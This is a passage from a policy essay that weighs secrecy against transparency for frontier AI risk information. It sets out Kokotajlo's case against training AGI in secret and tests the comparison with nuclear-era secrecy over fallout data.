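Finally, a fair objection to the third premise is that companies already disclose little, so classification might not hide much more. The government also has limited power to classify research that it neither owns nor paid for. But a company can later release data it has withheld, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their perplexity data, whereas it would need official permission to release classified data. Classification would also make leaking riskier for an employee who thinks the company is misleading the public about a danger. The employee now risks being fired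 or sued, but could go to prison if the information were classified.

### Kokotajlo's argument against secret training

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the future of AI, argues that training artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) in secret would be unsafe and unethical. It would be unsafe because a small group of insiders would decide whether the system was under control, while most of the experts who might spot a mistake would not know there was anything to examine. It would be unethical because a few people could gain enormous power without the public's knowledge or consent.

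Kokotajlo used to think that announcing progress would make rivals race harder. He now expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway, and expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies are doing even if the American public does not. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. A few congressional leaders did know about the bomb, but Soviet spies learned far more than most members of Congress.

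He wants companies to publish their most relevant internal measurements and let employees describe how they use unreleased models. He would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers access to every model a company uses internally, with heavy monitoring to prevent misuse.

Critics reply that these measures would help rivals a great deal, because rivals would learn which research directions work, raise money more easily, and train their own models on the answers of better ones. Misuse is a smaller worry, since a company can monitor 10,000 researchers more closely than millions of customers. Another objection is that the companies that guard their secrets best may also be the most careful about safety. If so, a transparency rule would do the most harm to the companies that people would prefer to keep ahead.

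Kokotajlo's defenders answer that if every company had to disclose, no American company would fall behind its American competitors by being honest. They add that people in the industry and their investors already have a good idea of what is going on, but that without credible published evidence, everyone else can dismiss it as hype.

The events of 2026 give his view some support. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public, but a Chinese company released a model with similar hacking abilities five months later. This doesn't show how much sooner rivals would have caught up if Anthropic had published more. His argument is persuasive for estimates of risk and the pace of research, where secrecy keeps the public from knowing how much danger it faces, but weak for methods of attack, which thousands of researchers would find hard to keep to themselves.

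### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

The nuclear comparison works well where an organization judges the danger of something it wants to promote, as the AEC did in 1965. AI companies earn money by releasing models, and they do much of the testing used to decide whether a model is safe to release. Anthropic's mistake with its survey may have been innocent, but it is the kind that is easy to make when an organization hopes for a particular answer.

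Information can also stay hidden without being classified. The AEC withheld the 1965 update without classifying it, and Anthropic redacted METR's report without a government order. A lawyer could threaten to sue the AEC under the Freedom of Information Act, but that law covers only federal agencies, so outsiders cannot use it to obtain papers that an AI company keeps to itself. Even if the government promised never to classify information about AI risk, outsiders might still see very little.

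The comparison is weaker on what outsiders can find out for themselves. Fallout landed on people who could measure it, as Japanese chemists did with the ash from the *Lucky Dragon*. Someone outside an AI company cannot take a sample of an unreleased model, and may not know that it exists.

Outsiders also cannot calculate what a model will do. A physicist in 1965 could estimate a reactor's stock of fission products from its power, but outsiders cannot tell from a model's perplexity which abilities it has. After OpenAI published its graph, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. To judge how dangerous an unreleased model is, outsiders need access to the model or its test results. Secrecy about such a model could therefore weaken scrutiny more than secrecy about fallout did.

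Very few people could run experiments on a power reactor, but outsiders can test a released AI model. Four organizations published tests of GLM-5.3 within about six weeks, and each found something different. The US government can classify its own assessment of a model like this, but it cannot stop others from assessing it. Outsiders can even test a closed model once customers can use it, though they cannot see how the company trained it.

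Delay also matters more with AI. The 1965 update was still relevant in 1973 because many of the reactors it concerned were running or under construction. An assessment of a 2026 model would be nearly useless to the public eight years later, so even a short delay hurts outsiders who want to influence a release. For the same reason, the government would rarely have a good reason to keep such an assessment secret for long.

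Instead of classifying information, the government can delay the publication of dangerous details, require companies to say what they have redacted, or place outside evaluators inside companies. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) mentions a pilot of such placements with OpenAI. Congress can question officials in closed session and hear from outsiders, as the Senate did when Apollo's chief executive testified about AI models with bad goals, but its members need to know enough to ask the right questions. Courts can order agencies to release wrongly withheld records, although judges usually defer to the government on national security.
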